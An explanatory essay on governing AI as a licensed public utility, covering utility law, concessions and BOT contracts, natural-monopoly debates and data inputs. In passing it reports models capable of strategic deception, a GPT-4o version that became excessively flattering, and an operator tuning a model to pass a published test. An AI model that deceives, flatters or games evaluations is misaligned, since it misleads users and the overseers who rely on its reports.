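# AI as a Public Utility Run by Licensed Private Operators

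## What would it mean to run AI as a licensed, user-paid utility?

In a licensed, user-paid AI utility, private companies would build and run an advanced AI service for the public, customers would pay for what they use, and a public body would set the terms through a licence, charter or concession contract. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave a much-quoted version of the idea on 11 March 2026 at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the asset manager BlackRock (Lichtenberg 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He foresaw intelligence becoming a utility like electricity or water, where "people buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*).

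Altman's sentence conflates a way of billing with a legal status. A filling station meters its petrol but is free to close or to set its own prices. A service can also have heavy public duties without metering its use. Many households pay a flat charge for water, and the World Bank's *What is a PPP*, a guide to public-private partnerships, describes highways that are free to drivers, where the government pays a private operator as long as the road stays available to the agreed standard. In his reported remarks, Altman described metered billing but didn't mention public duties.

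OpenAI already measures customers' usage, as a utility does. AI companies sell tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and produces. Most providers bill businesses by the token, while many consumers pay a monthly subscription. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports that Altman told the summit selling tokens would be the core business of companies like OpenAI.

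The missing duties start to matter when supply runs short. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman said that computing power is finite, so as demand grows AI companies will have to charge more per unit or leave some demand unmet, unless they build much more capacity. An ordinary company may do either, but a traditional utility has far less freedom, because a regulator controls its prices and it has a "duty to serve", which means it must supply anyone who asks and will pay the set price. Altman also said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a slogan from the energy industry that, he conceded, "didn't quite work". If AI did become that cheap, companies would not need to meter its use, but customers would still want to know whether the company could cut them off.

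### The duties of a public utility

A public utility is a business that supplies an essential service under special public duties, usually to serve anyone who asks at regulated prices. Most people think of electricity, water and sewers. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer by a Vanderbilt law professor, also includes railways, airlines, pipelines, the telegraph, the telephone and banking, along with older, less obvious examples such as wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths.

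The duties of a public utility are older than any of the networks. Cherry (2001), in *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State*, traces them to the medieval doctrine of the just price, which protected buyers and sellers from anyone who exploited their lack of bargaining power. From about the fourteenth century, English common law (the law that judges build up case by case) applied a version of this doctrine to "public callings". Anyone who offered a service to the public at large, such as an innkeeper, carrier, blacksmith or surgeon, had to charge reasonable prices, serve without discrimination and work with adequate care, skill and honesty. These obligations came with the trade, regardless of what the customer had negotiated.

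By the early nineteenth century, American judges let most businesses set whatever terms their customers would sign, and kept the old obligations only for businesses "affected with a public interest". In *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the US Supreme Court described three kinds of business in that group: companies with a public grant of privileges, such as railways; a few ancient occupations, including the keepers of inns, cabs and gristmills; and businesses that began as private concerns but came to hold a special position towards the public. Cherry puts the grain elevator in *Munn v. Illinois*, a landmark case in the field, in the third category. It had a strategic site, and much of the public found it highly inconvenient to deal with anyone else. If AI companies belong in this tradition, they fit the same category as the grain elevator, since their hold on customers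 comes from their market position and not from a government grant.

American law no longer requires that classification. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court held that there is "no closed class or category" of businesses affected with a public interest, and it widened the scope of regulation for every business. Cherry warns against the common reading that this made the older concept irrelevant. A utility must still provide adequate service and facilities, charge just and reasonable rates, and serve all applicants without undue discrimination, so that customers in similar circumstances get similar terms. The regulator, the public body that sets and enforces these conditions, has two main ways to decide what rate is reasonable. It can let the company earn a return on its rate base, which is the value of the assets it uses to provide the service, or it can set a price cap for several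 years and let the company keep any savings it makes in that time.

Utilities also carry heavier obligations, which they took on in exchange for government privileges such as a local monopoly or the power of eminent domain (the compulsory purchase of private land). A utility had to serve a whole territory, add capacity even where rates did not cover the cost, and get permission before withdrawing a service. This exchange shaped the American electricity industry in the early twentieth century. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes a legally protected monopoly that had an obligation to serve and was supervised by state commissions. The economic argument was that electricity is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more.

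The two origins suggest two levels of intervention for AI. A legislature could impose the basic duties on any company that sells AI to the public, much as the common law did with innkeepers. The heavier duties would be harder to justify without a grant of some kind, because no AI company has an exclusive territory in exchange for which it could be asked to provide universal service.

### Licences, charters and concessions

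A licence is official permission to do something, which comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. A charter is a licence that also sets terms for the company itself, such as who sits on its board and which lines of business it may enter; banks are the usual example. A concession is a contract in which a public body, the granting authority, gives a company the right to run a service. The company earns its income mainly from users and bears the risk of loss. In a build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract, the company finances and builds the assets, runs them for a fixed term and then hands them to the authority. In each of these arrangements, the operator is the private company that runs the service.

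| Arrangement | Who owns the assets? | Who bears the risk? | Who pays? | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public utility in private hands | The operator | The operator, within prices that a regulator controls | Users | A local electricity company |
| Licence | The operator | The operator | Customers | A mobile-phone network |
| Charter | The chartered company | The company and its investors | Customers | A national bank |
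| Concession | Usually the granting authority | The operator, for investment and the condition of the assets | Mainly users | A city water system under private management |
| Build-operate-transfer | The operator until handover, then the authority | The operator and its lenders, apart from risks the authority accepts by contract | Often one public buyer, sometimes users | A private power station that sells to a state electricity company, or a toll road |

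These categories overlap. An electricity company is a public utility and often holds a licence too. Licences and concessions differ most in ownership. A company that loses its licence keeps its plant but may no longer run it, whereas a concession holder gives the whole system back when the concession ends. The World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects* puts the usual length of a concession at 25 to 30 years, long enough to pay off the major initial investments.

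These terms are also used less consistently than the definitions above suggest. According to the World Bank, Brazilian law uses "concession" only for projects that users pay for in full, while Chile uses it for all its public-private partnerships, including those the government pays for. In common-law countries, many toll roads are called concessions although they look more like BOTs. A typical BOT sells its whole output to a single buyer, such as a state power company, rather than to the public. The buyer usually guarantees a minimum payment for having the plant available. A government could buy AI capacity this way and provide it free, but that would not be a user-paid utility, which is closer to a toll road.

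A user-paid utility can still receive public money. Governments sometimes supplement the fees in user-pays contracts, for instance to cover poorer customers when tariffs are capped, or to subsidise construction. Gizmodo took Altman's use of the word "utility" as a tacit admission that AI will need subsidy, which reads a lot into one word. It also recalled that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had suggested a federal "backstop" for financing the company's data centres, though executives later walked this back. A government that guaranteed an operator's debts would take on much of the risk that a concession is supposed to leave with the operator, however much users paid.

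French law, where the concession began, explicitly requires the operator to keep the service continuous, treat users equally and adapt the service as needs change. In return, it protects the operator against new concessions that would damage its rights. The first two obligations closely resemble the common-law duties of adequate service and non-discrimination. The obligation to adapt has no exact counterpart among the common-law duties, and it may matter most for a technology that changes within months.

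### The layers of the AI industry

A licence has to apply to a particular activity, and "AI" covers several. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones before it. Cloud computing companies own data centres full of chips and rent out the processing power. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compares the four layers to coal, the railways that carry it, the plants that burn it and the factories that use the power.

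*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) uses ChatGPT to show how the layers fit together. ChatGPT is an application, a chatbot that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. These are foundation models, meaning large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. OpenAI trained them largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Each question then requires running the trained model again, which is called inference. Other companies can build their own applications on OpenAI's models by sending requests through an application programming interface (API) and paying for each one.

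Chips are the least likely candidate for a utility licence because they are goods that buyers can resell. Sitaraman observes that utilities tend to sell services, which customers cannot trade among themselves, and that this gives the provider a kind of power over its customers.

Data centres look more like the old utilities because they are large, expensive and physical. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues for regulating this layer because a single very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and economies of scale favour established providers. The article also concedes that no one has successfully extended public utility law to a new industry in decades. According to Ramzanali, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold roughly two-thirds of the cloud market. A licence at this layer could guarantee rival model developers fair access to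 computing power, but it would do little directly for someone who objects to a model's price or behaviour.

Altman proposed metering the output of the model layer. Within that layer, inference resembles a utility service because it is continuous, billable by the unit and open to interruption. Training is closer to building the power station, and licensing applications would be like licensing every appliance that plugs into the wall. The most natural holder of an AI utility licence would therefore be the company that runs inference for the public, with data centres as the second candidate.

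Two facts about the industry complicate licensing. First, some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with enough computing power can then run. A licence on the developer would not cover others who run the model, so the law would have to license anyone who serves a model to the public, whether or not they trained it. Second, some companies are vertically integrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out cloud computing, offer models and control important applications, as Ramzanali and Rajan point out. A regulator that licensed only one layer of such a company would have to monitor that layer's dealings with the rest of the company or impose structural separation, a rule that a company may own one layer of an industry but not another that depends on it.

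### The proposals so far

The full model combines private operators, a licence, metered sales to the public, regulated prices and a duty to serve. It is still only a proposal for AI, and most published plans include only some of these features, for different reasons.

*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues for regulating foundation models because they share characteristics with electric infrastructure. Its urgency, however, comes from the harm AI could do. It cites OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and a report commissioned by the state of California on models capable of strategic deception. It also calls for a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI. These are serious reasons for public control, but utility law developed to protect customers who depended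 on a supplier. Apart from the old duty of care and skill, it offers little protection against a product that endangers people who never bought it, and requiring adequate service at a fair price could put such a product in more hands. The safety argument therefore supports licensing AI operators more than it supports regulating them as utilities.

In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, released a framework called the National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to obtain a public charter modelled on those of national banks. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it a bill, but nobody had introduced it in Congress by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the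 Federal Trade Commission, backed the plan by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, a list that features dangerous products at least as prominently as essential services.

Neutrality rules take a single duty from utility law. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality among similar customers, including the providers' own applications, but would not regulate the general level of prices. The cloud proposals apply similar duties to data centres. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper summarised in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, includes utility-style regulation among several reforms for Congress to consider if AI investment collapses, along with converting stranded data centres into a public cloud.

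Other plans would give the public more than a regulator's role. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* calls for "public AI", with affordable universal access, ultimate public control over development, and public investment in each layer of the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to acquire shares in AI companies, a plan that *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) lists among the ideas before American voters. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a US Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, called for both public ownership and utility regulation during his campaign, according to Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*.

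## Does AI resemble the services that became regulated utilities?

Services became utilities on two grounds, natural monopoly and necessity. In a natural monopoly, competition tends to waste money and collapse, so a regulator holds down the survivor's prices. Necessity is a ground for regulation regardless of costs, because people who can't do without a service are exposed to whoever controls it, even when they have several suppliers to choose from. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman made this kind of private power central to *The New Utilities* (2018), an article on the revival of the public-utility concept.

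Necessity is an older ground for regulation than natural monopoly, since innkeepers and blacksmiths owed public duties long before economists had a theory of monopoly. Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), cites fellow legal scholar William Boyd's view that the later focus on natural monopoly obscured an idea of economic justice within utility law. The choice of ground affects what an AI licence could reasonably contain. Natural monopoly supports price control and perhaps an exclusive franchise, while necessity supports the basic duties of service and fair treatment, even where many firms compete.

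### The cost of a second model

Economists test for natural monopoly by comparing total costs. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which one company can supply a quantity q. The cost function is "subadditive", and the market a natural monopoly, if the following holds however two companies divide the output:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering each request costs one cent. If two companies split the requests instead of one company answering them all, the total cost of answering stays the same, but each company has to train a model, so together they spend an extra $1 billion.

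| Requests a year | Cost with one company | Cost with two companies | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 91% |
| 100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |

With this cost function, AI passes the test at every level of demand, but so would almost any software. Passing also matters much less in a large market than in a small one. Customers might pay 9% more for a choice of supplier in a large market, especially if rivalry improves the models, but refuse to pay 91% more in a small one.

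The example also shows how competition can fail. Once both models exist, serving another request costs either company one cent. If customers see the two products as identical, each company gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches one cent, and neither recovers its $1 billion. One company eventually leaves the market, or investors foresee the problem and never pay for the second model.

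The simple formula assumes that a large company can expand as cheaply as a small one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) question this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* with the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second company might build the next one more cheaply than the first. The comparison only partly fits AI, because a company that has trained its model can add chips without training it again, while a newcomer needs both the chips and a model.

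Lawyers also disagree about how strictly to apply the test. McNish (2026) complains that economists turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn" that they can describe in theory but never find in practice. McNish proposes a five-part test instead, with the big technology companies in mind.

### The case for a natural monopoly

The main legal argument predates ChatGPT. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) found that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. In machine learning, the first successful product would attract users whose activity supplies new training data, and the data would improve the product, which would attract more users. Narechania also wrote that the average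 computing cost per query keeps falling as a system answers more queries, as it does in the table above.

He qualified the argument in ways that later summaries often omit. As Goldstein and Salib point out, he conceded that software is cheap to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so competition wastes less, and that different products can share a market if customers' tastes differ. He also noted that new technology had ended earlier natural monopolies, as when lorries began competing with railways and mobile phones replaced landlines. Yet *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote two years later, credits his earlier article with showing that machine learning has natural monopoly characteristics "even under narrow economic definitions". The earlier article had claimed only that some applications may be natural monopolies.

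Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found a strong tendency towards concentration among the most advanced models, which they attributed to the fixed costs of training, and they foresaw a potential market as large as the whole economy. They wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the products that depend on them. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), is more cautious. It describes "fierce competition among the leading players" and says that economies of scale and scope may increase concentration in the future. It also examines the danger of "tipping", in which one of several competitors comes to dominate the market.

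Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) of RAND, an American research organisation, broke the question into several criteria in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. Ramzanali and Rajan list the study among works that attribute natural monopoly features to the market. Besides subadditive costs, the criteria include sunk costs, which a company can't recover if it leaves the market; the savings from using one model for several lines of business; and product homogeneity, or how alike the competing products are. Homogeneity may be the hardest criterion for AI to meet, because two models can give noticeably different answers to the same question, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it.

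Goldstein and Salib object that all of this work is out of date. It came before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained V3 model in late 2024, and before developers made reinforcement learning their main way of improving models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments, and much less on records of what users typed.

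That weakens the network effect considerably. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also concludes that competition authorities have overstated the advantage that data gives large platforms. The network effect could still return. Goldstein and Salib concede that a model learning an electrician's trade, for example, might need to watch and direct people doing real jobs, but they doubt that even then the scarce resource would be sheer volume of data.

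### What the market shows

The technical lead has changed hands repeatedly. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the two to three years before they wrote: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, got ahead of Google even though in 2017 Google had the money and the computing power, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

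The newcomers did need the giants' money, however. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have also invested billions in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib reply that capital always comes from earlier successes and that none of these investors controls either company outright. That answers the charge that the newcomers are subsidiaries, but a competitor that relies on its rivals for cash and data centres is less independent than the list of leaders suggests.

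Market shares have also shifted. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in ranking it first. Ramzanali and Rajan, who report the figures, note that OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023 and attribute part of the change to AI coding tools.

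A market can be unstable and concentrated at once. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Menlo's four figures give about 2,800, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market for business access to AI models is therefore an oligopoly, a market with a few powerful sellers, but its leading company can lose the lead within two years and so doesn't much resemble a local water company.

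The cost figures are harder to interpret. Goldstein and Salib argue that the relevant measure is fixed cost relative to demand. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, suggest that serving ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and compare both with expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. On these estimates, a second company with an equally expensive model would raise the total cost of serving the same customers from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17%.

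The true figure is probably higher, because the cost of a single training run doesn't include the research and failed experiments behind it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies make heavy losses, which they attribute mainly to investment in research, development and growth. But if a company has to repeat much of that investment every year to keep up, that spending is a fixed cost of staying in business, which every serious rival also has to pay.

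Catching up costs much less than leading. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better techniques halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Returns to computing power also diminish steeply, because performance follows a power law. If a model's error falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, for instance, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by only 11%. A competitor with a tenth of the budget can therefore come quite close to the leader.

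OpenAI has said that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which performed far better. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's published methods.

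The cost of building the most capable models, however, has risen. Epoch AI also estimated in June 2024 that the computing cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. Entry into the market as a whole may therefore be getting easier while entry at the top gets harder. If so, a law that licensed only the most capable models would cover the less competitive part of the market.

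### Is inference becoming a commodity?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main reason to expect lasting competition behind the frontier. Goldstein and Salib say that these models consistently match the leading models of six months earlier, but their source is a *Time* article from November 2024, which is old for this industry. Ramzanali and Rajan say only that some evidence suggests the gap between open-weight and leading models has narrowed.

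Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Customers can switch between hosts without changing the model, and competition should push the price towards the cost of chips and electricity. In that sense, inference on an open model is already close to a commodity. Goldstein and Salib expect the same of each frontier advance within months, as cheaper competitors reproduce it. They point to the steep fall in developers' prices per token.

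In one scenario for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year in a world economy six times its present size, yet competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, roughly what an American grocery chain earns. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows that an industry can be enormous and indispensable without earning monopoly profits for a price regulator to remove.

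So far, customers haven't treated models as interchangeable. By Menlo's figures, 88% of business spending on APIs goes to three companies that keep the weights of their main models private. Spending figures understate the use of cheap models and omit companies that run open models on their own machines. Even so, many buyers evidently think the latest model is worth a premium. Goldstein and Salib partly agree, since they also argue that customers like different models for different things and may keep paying for several. This variety in preferences makes a single monopoly less likely, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that model outputs will become a commodity, because a customer who strongly prefers one model is easier to overcharge.

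*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. A developer can stop publishing weights at any time, and some developers already attach conditions to their use. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta requires certain heavy users of its open Llama models to sign licensing agreements, and that it could in principle use these agreements to favour some customers over others.

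### Serial monopoly

Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that a market whose leaders keep changing might still be a "serial monopoly". Each leader would have monopoly power for a short time, perhaps the months after it releases a major model, and then lose it to the next.

If one company released the only model that could reliably do a certain kind of legal work, makers of legal software would have to buy from that company at its price while it promoted a legal product of its own. If a rival's model took six months to catch up, the company's product might by then have won law firms that are reluctant to switch. The damage to the legal software market would remain even after the rival took the lead in models. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that small leads compound this way when technology moves fast. They also warn that a temporary lead might become permanent if models could improve themselves better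 than people can improve them.

Goldstein and Salib describe much the same cycle and welcome it. They read the work of economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation is greatest when companies face real competition but can still profit from an advance. A few months of high profits would reward the leader for its investment, and cheaper competitors would then take those profits away.

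The disagreement is about whether the harm a leading company does lasts after it loses its lead. High prices usually fall once a rival arrives, but a start-up that has gone out of business doesn't come back. The case for fair-dealing rules is therefore stronger than the case for price control. Price control would also suit a serial monopoly badly, because another company might replace the leader before a regulator had set its price cap. Fair-dealing rules that apply to every large provider all the time don't require the regulator to keep identifying the current monopolist.

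### Dependence without monopoly

On the necessity ground, the number of suppliers matters less than how much users depend on them. Cohen quotes one definition, from a textbook by Morgan Ricks and colleagues, that covers "essential, general-purpose services" that customers receive more or less continuously. AI models are general-purpose and companies supply them continuously, but whether they are essential depends on the user.

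AI services probably aren't essential to most households yet. More than half of American adults say they use generative AI, according to a survey Cohen cites, but many people use things they could easily give up. Businesses built on another company's model are in a weaker position. About half the start-ups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, were building AI applications, mostly on other companies' foundation models. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI might buy it, Windsurf had difficulty because it lost a particular supplier at short notice, even though others existed.

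Dependence can also grow without anyone noticing. Cohen observes that people stop seeing infrastructure once they have formed habits around it, and recognise how much they rely on it only when it breaks down. A legislature that waited for proof of necessity might get it from a serious failure. *An Antimonopoly Approach* also argues for acting early on political grounds, because delay gives companies time to entrench their power. But rules written for today's chatbots may fit later services poorly.

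In a blog post of May 2026, *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson answers yes because of the companies' size and reach. She argues that democratic governments must be able to regulate the businesses within their jurisdiction, and that these companies operate across borders on a scale the old utilities never did. She proposes treaties through which governments would regulate such companies jointly and share the tax revenue. She also applies the same reasoning to drug makers, banks and consultancies. Size may justify strong regulation of all of them, but it doesn't show which businesses should have a duty to serve.

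### What utility law leaves out

Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to the utility model. Her main argument is that utility law concentrates on who receives a service and what they pay, and largely leaves companies to decide what goes into it and how to design it. A regulator could therefore guarantee everyone equal access, at a fair price, to a model that invents its sources.

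Her evidence comes from electricity and water. A local grid can be a natural monopoly whether it runs on coal, nuclear, hydro, wind or solar power. A city's water can come from a river, an aquifer, a desalination plant or a watershed hundreds of miles away. These choices have large public consequences, but traditional regulation focused on adequate returns for the company and fair treatment for its customers. When climate change and water shortages made the choices urgent, some of the strongest resistance to change came from established companies, which benefited from rules designed to keep inputs cheap. Separate laws, such as the US Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act, limited pollution from power plants.

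Data is the neglected input to AI. Leading models learn partly from social media posts, advertising and, increasingly, text generated by other models. Cohen emphasises that social media companies designed their platforms to produce whatever holds attention and spreads, so the data contain those patterns as well as the words. She blames this data for "simulation", her term for what developers call hallucination (presenting fiction as fact), and for "sociopathy", her term for amoral or antisocial output, which developers usually treat as a technical problem of alignment. She thinks larger models and more of the same data will almost certainly make both worse.

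The usual utility remedies wouldn't address the cause. Non-discrimination rules apply to the output, after bias has entered through the data. Wider access to computing power could help new developers but also increase the industry's dependence on huge data centres that use a lot of energy. Cohen supports a proposal by Rahman and Zephyr Teachout, another legal scholar, to ban advertising based on people's online behaviour, but notes that companies could still collect behavioural data and train models on it.

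Narechania is more hopeful about utility law. His 2022 article argues that it could limit intrusive data collection and "algorithmic redlining", in which biased systems shut out particular groups. Regulators do have some power over the quality of a service, so he and Cohen differ mainly on whether regulators would use that power to control inputs. The record in electricity and water favours Cohen. Her diagnosis of AI is less well supported, because she relies mostly on examples to link platform data to bad output. Comparing similar models trained on different data would be a better test, and a regulator would want that evidence before forcing companies to rebuild their datasets.

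An AI licence can go beyond the limits of utility law, because a legislature can attach conditions about inputs as well as prices. A disclosure requirement would be the easiest to add. An operator could have to file a record of where each model's training data came from and how its developer selected and organised the data, without publishing the data themselves. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a project modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components, already provides a template. Cohen insists that the government make disclosure compulsory and enforce it, because financial regulation has shown the danger of relying on companies and the auditors they hire. A licence could also require records of any synthetic (model-generated) data and limit energy use.

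A ban on certain inputs would be more ambitious. Cohen suggests treating three kinds of data like hazardous chemicals and removing them from the supply chain: data about what keeps users engaged, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake activity. A licence could forbid operators to serve models trained on such data, but this would be difficult to enforce because an operator that hosts someone else's open-weight model may be unable to find out what data it was trained on. A strict ban could therefore exclude many of the models that now provide competition. In the United States, companies would probably also challenge the ban as a restriction on speech. Cohen thinks that objection should fail, but she doesn't argue the point in full.

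Other parts of Cohen's programme can't be achieved through an AI operator's licence. Licence conditions can't change the design of the social media platforms where much of the data originates, unless the operator owns those platforms too. Creating well-curated public datasets and funding research into models that learn from less data would take public money and institutions such as libraries. Energy limits would apply only in the country that set them, and Cohen notes that when governments tried to restrain Bitcoin miners, the miners moved abroad or hijacked other people's computers.

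## How would a concession or build-operate-transfer contract for AI work?

A government that wants more say over an AI service than a licence allows could commission the service by contract. A concession or build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract fixes what a single operator must supply, how it earns money and what happens to the assets at the end. No known AI service runs under such a contract, though the European Union is seeking bidders for its related "AI gigafactories" scheme. The standard contract comes from roads, water systems and power stations. Most of its terms would work for AI with some adjustment, but the handover at the end would not.

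Suppose a government awards an operator a contract for a national AI service. The operator will spend $4 billion on a site, buildings and a power connection, and $6 billion on chips.

### From specification to penalties

The contract begins with a service specification. According to the World Bank, it should define the result the public wants and let the operator decide how to achieve it. Just as a road contract can specify open lanes and a sound surface, an AI contract could set how many tokens the service must be able to process each day, the maximum wait for a reply and the permitted downtime. A requirement of 99.9% availability would allow just under nine hours of downtime a year.

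The quality of the answers is much harder to specify in a contract. Lux (2026), in *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure*, warns that a private partner works towards whatever the contract measures and enforces. He finds that private companies have done reasonably well at building and maintaining hospitals in Britain, Canada and Turkey, but that contracts extending to medical treatment have a more uneven record because good treatment is harder to define. An AI data centre resembles the hospital building, and the model resembles the treatment. An operator paid according to a published test would have a reason to tune the model to that test. Secret and frequently changed questions would help, but no test could cover everything people ask.

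The winning bidders then set up a project company to sign the contract, own the assets and borrow the money. Lenders usually want it to do nothing else, so that trouble in a shareholder's other businesses can't affect the project. According to the World Bank, the buyer also wants the main shareholders to stay for some years, since it probably chose them for their expertise. The shareholders of the AI company might include a data-centre builder, an investment fund and a model developer. A water project company can hold nearly everything it needs to supply water. The AI project company would own a site and chips, but it might only have permission to run a model that the developer trains elsewhere for customers around the world. If the developer lost interest, the project company would still have an expensive data centre, but no very good model to run on it.

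The operator has to raise its $10 billion before it earns anything. BOT lenders typically have little or no claim on the shareholders' other assets, so they depend on the project's future revenue. Forecasts of that revenue can be badly wrong. Lux recounts that traffic on two toll motorways near Madrid, the R-3 and R-5, reached only 16% of the forecast. Several concession companies in Madrid's toll network became insolvent, and the government's bailout exceeded €5 billion. If the hypothetical operator expected $2.5 billion a year from users, 16% of that would be $400 million. AI usage may be harder to forecast than traffic, because customers can easily switch to a rival.

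A buyer that guarantees minimum payments, as some do for BOT power stations, can reduce this risk. The public then bears much of the demand risk, which Lux considers right when the operator can neither control nor predict demand. But an AI operator has some control over demand, because better models attract more customers. A guarantee that covered the debt on the site but not on the chips would make borrowing easier and still give the operator a strong reason to attract users.

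During construction, the project company normally passes the risk of delays and cost overruns to a building contractor. A power station also needs a fuel contract, sometimes with the same state company that buys its electricity. An AI project would similarly need a long-term electricity supply and an order for chips. Before the service opens, engineers would test the plant, and the authority would need to test the model separately.

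Once the service is running, the case for a long contract rests on bundling, which means making one company responsible for both building and operating. A company that must maintain a road for thirty years has a reason to build it well. Similarly, an AI operator that pays its own electricity bills has a reason to buy efficient chips and cooling. This incentive is weaker for the model, because no developer builds one to last thirty years. The authority would need an explicit rule for replacing it, such as requiring the public service to offer a model no more than six months behind the developer's best commercial one. This rule is better settled at the start, because the law limits later changes to a public contract.

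The World Bank recommends setting penalties so that the operator's income, after costs, rises as the service approaches the required standard. Serious and persistent failure should end the contract, on financial terms that never make it attractive for the operator to quit. A draft hosting agreement by EuroHPC JU (2022), the body through which the EU and its partner countries develop supercomputers, contains sections on liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance for a breach), insurance and termination. Fixed deductions would suit AI outages, since both sides can measure how long they last. Deductions for bad answers would first require both sides to agree on which answers were bad. An authority may also reserve the right to run a failing service temporarily.

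### What would the operator hand over?

At the end of a water concession, the authority usually receives a working system, including the parts the operator bought. An AI service depends on several things with different owners and very different useful lives.

Land, buildings and power connections are the easiest to transfer because they last for decades and remain useful whichever AI model the data centre runs. The authority might own the land from the start and lease it to the project company. It could also take ownership of the buildings as soon as they are built, under a variant called build-transfer-operate. The World Bank says that legal title often matters less than the right to earn money from an asset. The authority should still check who controls the power connection, because the local grid company may own part of it and the data centre can't run without enough electricity.

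The project company owns the chips unless it leases them. They are easy to hand over but lose value quickly, so the handover date matters.

Weights are only a file, so they look even easier to transfer, but the developer and anyone who later obtains them can keep a copy. The developer of a leading private model may be selling access to the same weights all over the world, so it would probably either refuse to hand them over or charge for the risk of losing that business.

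The authority might gain surprisingly little from a permanent transfer of the model. If training costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $5.5 million five years later. An old model can still matter to a hospital or tax office that has built and tested its systems around it. A right to keep running the final version for a year or two after the contract ends would protect these customers, and a developer might accept that more readily than a permanent transfer.

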